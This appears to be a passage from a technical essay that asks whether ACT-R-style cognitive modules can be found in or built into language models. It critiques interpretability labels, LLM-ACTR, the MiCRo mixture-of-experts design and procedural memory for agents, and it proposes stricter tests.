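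Yu and colleagues' labels have the same weakness. They report that all their modules correspond to interpretable functions, but a language model will produce a plausible summary of almost any collection of texts. To test the labels, they could also have generated summaries of random collections, then checked whether a second judge could predict which new texts would activate each module from the real summaries but not from the random ones.

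### An independent check

A label is informative when it predicts something that wasn't used to choose it. For attention heads, researchers could write down the criteria for each stage in advance and add a category for heads that fit no stage. Two people would then independently label each head from its attention patterns, without seeing any results of disabling heads.

If the labels are accurate, disabling the "knowledge recalling" heads should impair a model's answers to questions it must answer from memory, but do much less harm when the prompt contains the answer. Following Hod and colleagues, the researchers could compare this group with 19 random groups that have the same number of heads in each layer. If the labels meant nothing, the labelled group would have a 1 in 20 chance of showing the most selective damage of the 20 groups.

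A head also should not be labelled with the name of the test used to find it. In two small Llama models, Bair and colleagues found heads that seemed specific to hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Disabling one of them also reduced the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge to chance, but barely changed its scores on three other tests. The head probably had more to do with a certain kind of multiple-choice question than with hazardous knowledge.

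A stricter check would keep the theory out of the search altogether. One team would group heads by their effects on many tasks, while another would label the same heads using ACT-R's functions. The adjusted Rand index would then measure whether the two groupings agreed more than expected by chance. Bhandari and colleagues used a similar design and found an index of about zero, but they grouped skills rather than heads and used a scheme other than ACT-R's.

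### Are neurons the wrong thing to group?

These searches might also miss ACT-R's modules because of superposition. This can happen even when a network has no more features than neurons. Suppose that a network represents its goal by a number *g* and the state of the problem by a number *s*. Neuron 1 has activity *g* + *s* and neuron 2 has activity *g* − *s*, so each neuron's activity depends on both numbers.

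Adding the two neurons' activities gives 2*g* and subtracting them gives 2*s*, so the goal and the problem state are perfectly separate as directions in the space of those activities. But if *g* and *s* vary independently and by the same amount, the two neurons are uncorrelated, and a method that groups neurons by correlation would have no basis for grouping them. It could return two modules, each a mixture of goal and problem state. Disabling either neuron would damage both functions, and the researcher might conclude that the network does not separate them.

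Using larger units does not necessarily solve this. In the models that Bair and colleagues studied, attention heads come in small groups that share keys and values, and several heads for one capability sometimes belonged to the same group. A single head may therefore be too small a unit in some cases, though some heads may also perform several functions.

An alternative is to group features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Yu and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which such features clustered by meaning. This again separates features by subject, and not necessarily by the operations they take part in.

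Researchers could look for operations by grouping features that are active on the same tokens, using texts that vary the subject and the operation independently. A retrieval module would then appear as a group of features that are active when the model recalls a fact about law, cooking or algebra, and inactive when the prompt supplies the same fact. Removing those features should impair recall in all three subjects.

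## Networks with cognitive modules built in

Anyone searching a trained network for modules has to guess which neurons, heads or directions belong together. A designer can avoid this guesswork by setting each module's boundary and name before training.

But training changes any weight if doing so reduces the error, whatever the designer named the part it belongs to. A part called "memory" may therefore end up doing calculations while other parts store information. Something like this happens in ordinary transformers. Attention is meant to move information between positions, but in Peng and colleagues' small network it could also store facts. The design guarantees what each part does only if no training follows, as in the production systems that Smolensky and colleagues compiled into a transformer's weights. In a trained network, a module's name is a hypothesis about what the module does,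 though an unusually easy one to test.

### Training a language model on an ACT-R simulation

In *Cognitive LLMs*, Wu, Oltramari and colleagues tried to transfer the knowledge in an ACT-R model to a language model, using a method called LLM-ACTR. In their task, the manager of a manufacturing plant has to reduce production time in one of two sections, pre-assembly or assembly. Either choice will increase defects, and the manager wants the smaller increase.

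The ACT-R model has 18 production rules and three strategies. The novice strategy uses almost no information about the problem, and one log includes the line "assembly is always a good place to reduce time!" The expert strategy uses the imaginal buffer to calculate how much defects would rise in each section, then compares the two. After each decision, the model evaluates the staffing cost and rewards or penalises the rules it used. In one run, a penalty lowered a novice rule's utility from 3 to 1.96. After 15 or 16 decisions, the simulated manager consistently behaved like an expert.

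The full method has four steps:

1. The researchers ran the ACT-R model to collect 2,012 decisions, along with logs of the rules that fired and the utilities that changed.
2. A separate network turned each line of 240 logs into a vector. The researchers compressed these vectors, joined those from each log end to end, padded the shorter logs, and averaged the results into a single "content vector".
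3. They added the content vector to the running vector in an early layer of LLaMA-2, a language model from 2023.
4. They put a classifier on top of the last layer and fine-tuned the model to make the same choices as the ACT-R model.

The main experiment in *Cognitive LLMs* used only the decisions, without the content vector. The table shows how well a LLaMA-2 model with 13 billion parameters predicted the ACT-R model's choices on new problems. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability LLaMA-2 gave to the right choice, so lower is better.

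| | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 48.3% | 0.693 |
| LLaMA-2, not fine-tuned | 35.6% | 1.133 |
| LLaMA-2, fine-tuned on the ACT-R model's choices | 65.8% | 0.653 |

The untuned model is a poor baseline for judging this apparently large improvement. It did worse than guessing, even though Wu and colleagues describe it as using chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out steps before it answers. If it never answered outside the two options, swapping each answer for the other would have given 64.4%, almost as good as the fine-tuned model.

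A program that ignored the problem might also have done about as well. If, for example, 65% of the ACT-R model's choices were "assembly", a program that always gave "assembly" a probability of 65% would have an accuracy of 65% and a loss of 0.647. The comparison included no such program, so the fine-tuned model may have learned little more than which option was more common.

Another result supports this. A simple classifier using the untuned model's last layer predicted the choice 64% of the time. When it also had to predict whether the strategy was novice, intermediate or expert, its accuracy fell to 42%, even though the prompt now included an explanation of the strategy.

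### Matching decisions or copying steps?

The content vector is the part of the method that might have transferred ACT-R's reasoning as well as its choices. *LLM-ACTR*, a companion paper by the same researchers, tested it using a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters. The loss was 0.65 with the vector and fine-tuning, compared with 0.904 for the untuned model. Adding the vector lowered the average loss only slightly compared with fine-tuning alone, though it also made the loss steadier from one round of training to the next.

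Wu and colleagues accept that the vector had limited influence, and partly blame the padding. There are more basic reasons to doubt that it conveyed ACT-R's steps. The vector is the same for every problem, so it can't represent what the imaginal buffer would contain for a particular problem. The researchers also let training change the vector, so it may have lost whatever information it held about ACT-R. They could have checked whether that information mattered by training a second model with a random vector of the same size, but they compared their model only with models that had no added vector.

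Neither paper reports a test of whether the fine-tuned network uses ACT-R's steps internally. In the closest analysis, the compressed log vectors fell into distinct groups for rules, goals, utility updates and so on. But these were the vectors before they entered LLaMA, and the grouping is unsurprising because many lines of the logs name the module in words. LLM-ACTR is therefore evidence that a language model can partly match the decisions of an ACT-R simulation, which the researchers say still needs more detailed human data.

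An internal test would be fairly easy to design here because the ACT-R model supplies an algorithm with known variables. Suppose that defects would rise by 2% if the manager chose pre-assembly and by 5% with assembly, so an expert would choose pre-assembly. The researcher could run the network on another problem, in which the figure for assembly is 1%, and copy only the state that seems to hold this figure into the first problem. The network should then switch to assembly, but it should not switch if the copied figure were 4%. A network that had merely learned to favour assembly would have no state that behaved this way.

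### Four experts named after brain networks

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, built modules into the language model itself. Their design, MiCRo, has four experts in every layer:

- The Language expert is named for what the human language network does.
- The Logic expert corresponds to the multiple-demand network.
- The Social expert corresponds to the theory-of-mind network.
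- The World expert corresponds to the default mode network, which is active when people rest, remember or imagine events.

These are closer to subjects than to ACT-R's operations. Still, MiCRo offers a good test of whether designed roles survive training.

The researchers built versions of MiCRo from five small pretrained models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters. They made four copies of every layer, and a router sent each token to one copy. Ordinary mixture-of-experts models copy only the MLPs, but MiCRo copies the attention heads too. When the researchers tried copying only the MLPs, the copies did not specialise as clearly at some model sizes.

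Training had three stages:

1. The researchers collected 3,055 questions with step-by-step answers, many of them written by OpenAI's o1 model. Another model, GPT-4o, labelled each sentence of the answers with one of the four experts, and each expert trained on the sentences that had its label.
2. The researchers froze the experts and trained the router on the same data, so that it learned where to send each token without the labels.
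3. They trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples. These had no labels, and nothing in this stage rewarded an expert for keeping to its role.

The division survived the last stage, which used about 300 times as many examples as the first and could easily have erased it. Routing stayed much the same throughout, with arithmetic going mainly to the Logic expert and questions about people to the Social expert. On a separate set of sentences, the router's tendency to select the Social expert correlated at 0.7 with people's ratings of how much each sentence was about mental states.

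### What removing an expert does

In the two Llama versions of MiCRo, removing the Logic expert greatly lowered scores on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH. Removing the Social expert slightly improved both scores. Removing the Language expert lowered scores on all the tests.

Results were less clear on MMLU and BBH, two collections of tests that cover many subjects. Some groups of questions depended mostly on the expected expert, while others drew on several. This may be partly because GPT-4o, which had also sorted these tests into the four domains, made some odd choices. It put college physics under World, although the researchers had used physics questions to train the Logic expert. It also put a logic puzzle about who is lying under Social.

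Hanna and colleagues warn that setting parts of a network to zero can do harm unrelated to their function, because the rest of the network then receives activity unlike any in training. This could explain some of the damage from removing the Language expert, which handles many tokens in the early layers whatever the subject. But it can't easily explain why removing the Logic expert harmed mathematics while removing the Social expert helped.

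The built-in division seems to have done little harm to accuracy. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared MiCRo with a standard model and with a model that had four experts but no labels, all trained on the same amount of data. MiCRo matched or beat the unlabelled experts on average. The version with 1 billion parameters gained significantly, while the version with 3 billion differed significantly only on some tests. The researchers report even higher scores after removing the least useful expert, but on MMLU and BBH they took the best result for each subtask, which inflates those scores. MiCRo also needs about four times as much memory for its layers, and nobody had yet shown that the method works above 3 billion parameters.

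### Do the experts deserve their names?

Stable routing shows that the same kinds of token keep going to the same expert, but not what the expert does with them. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) recorded the routing in Command A+, an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with 218 billion parameters, and fixed a map of expert families before testing it by disabling experts. Most of the apparent modularity disappeared in that test. Removing experts from MiCRo gave stronger evidence of modularity, at least for Logic, but the MiCRo models are much smaller and their experts began with assigned roles.

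AlKhamissi and colleagues also checked the experts with localisers that had not been used in training. These localisers had earlier been used to look for language, multiple-demand and theory-of-mind units in ordinary language models. The team applied them to see which experts contained the most selective units.

| Localiser | Where the selective units were |
|---|---|
| Language | Mostly in the Language expert in early layers, but in the World expert in later ones |
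| Multiple-demand | Mostly in the Logic expert |
| Theory of mind | Only weakly concentrated in the Social expert, though more so in the larger model |

The language result is the best evidence that an expert's label can stop being accurate, or may never have been fully accurate. By the later layers, the units that respond most to sentences are mainly in an expert with a different label. The Language expert may be closer to a general first stage of processing, which would also explain why removing it harms everything.

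The Logic expert's success is not fully independent of its training, because the localiser uses sums and the researchers had trained this expert on mathematics. If the expert is comparable to the multiple-demand network, it should also respond more to a hard question about people than to an easy one. The Social expert's localiser uses so few stories that its weak result is little evidence either way.

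The names also depend on how researchers interpret the brain. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) trained small sets of added weights on text from different cognitive domains, compared the resulting models with brain scans, and found that the specialised models matched the corresponding brain systems better. But part of the study paired the default mode network with social cognition, whereas MiCRo uses that network as the model for world knowledge.

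Two features of MiCRo's training make it easier for experts to keep their labelled roles. Every expert began as a copy of a layer that could already handle all four domains, and the unlabelled stage was a single pass of fine-tuning. Experts trained from scratch might be less likely to keep those roles. But suitable training can also make experts more separable. The Decoder's *Researchers train AI model that hits near-full performance with just 12.5 percent* describes EMO, which kept nearly all its performance with 16 of its 128 experts, while a standard mixture-of-experts model deteriorated sharply.

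MiCRo's comparisons also don't include a model with different labels. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that their method would work for any meaningful division, such as technical fields or natural languages. If so, the fact that the four labels still fit after training is evidence that training preserves an initial division, not that these four divisions suit a language model especially well.

The same training method could test ACT-R's division. One model could learn from worked solutions whose sentences are labelled by step. In a solution to 7x + 3 = 38, the labels could include "set a goal" ("Now get rid of the 7"), "retrieve a fact" ("38 − 3 is 35") and "update the problem" ("So 7x = 35"). A second model could use MiCRo's labels, and a third could use arbitrary ones. If the ACT-R experts kept their roles through a long unlabelled stage and the arbitrary experts did not, that would be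 evidence that the division suits the network. If all three sets of experts kept their roles equally well, the result would show only that early training has a lasting effect.

### Memory outside the network

Agent programs leave the language model unchanged and put the modules around it. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (Leung, Shen and Ye, 2026) distinguishes three stores in such programs: semantic memory, which is roughly ACT-R's declarative memory; episodic memory, which records what the agent has done; and procedural memory. The prompt serves as working memory, since a stored item can affect the model only after the program copies it into the prompt.

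Their main example of procedural memory is a graph of goals for the video game Minecraft. A language model extracted the goals and their requirements from 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files. To craft a diamond axe, the player needs diamonds and sticks. Mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, which requires iron ingots, and so on. When the agent receives a task, the program finds the relevant part of the graph and adds it to the prompt, and the language model uses it to plan.

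People can read and correct this kind of memory. If the agent tries to mine diamonds without an iron pickaxe, a supervisor can check whether the graph lacked that requirement or the model ignored it. *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* (2025) adds that developers can retrain or upgrade one module without rebuilding the whole system.

Training the language model cannot turn a database into something else, so these labels won't drift as MiCRo's might, but they can still be misleading. In ACT-R's terms, "a diamond axe requires diamonds and sticks" is a fact, and the goal graph is like the instructions that ACT-R stores as chunks. ACT-R uses rules to carry out those instructions. The counterpart of these rules is the process by which the language model turns the graph into a plan, which remains unexplained. Leung and colleagues themselves say that the procedures a model learns in training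 are hard to inspect. *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* treats the language model as the procedural memory, so the two papers apply the same name to opposite sides of the boundary between the model and its external memory.

The model also may not rely on the store. Leung and colleagues argue that an agent's path through the graph is a real account of its reasoning, not one made up afterwards. This is most convincing for the strictest version of their design, in which the program rejects any action the graph does not yet allow. Even then, the graph shows which actions were permitted, but not why the model proposed them. In the looser version, the graph is only text in the prompt, and the model could plan from what it learned about Minecraft in training instead.

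The Minecraft experiments provide some evidence on this. Errors in the graph made the agent perform worse, so the model was probably using the graph. But planning was sometimes still possible despite the errors. Leung and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, though it could also mean that the model relied on its own knowledge instead.

Editing the graph could distinguish between these explanations. A researcher could invent a tool that appears nowhere in the training data, add its recipe to the graph, and change one ingredient. If the agent's plan changes to match, the agent is using the graph as its memory. To find out how the model turns the recipe into a plan, the researcher would still have to intervene inside the network.
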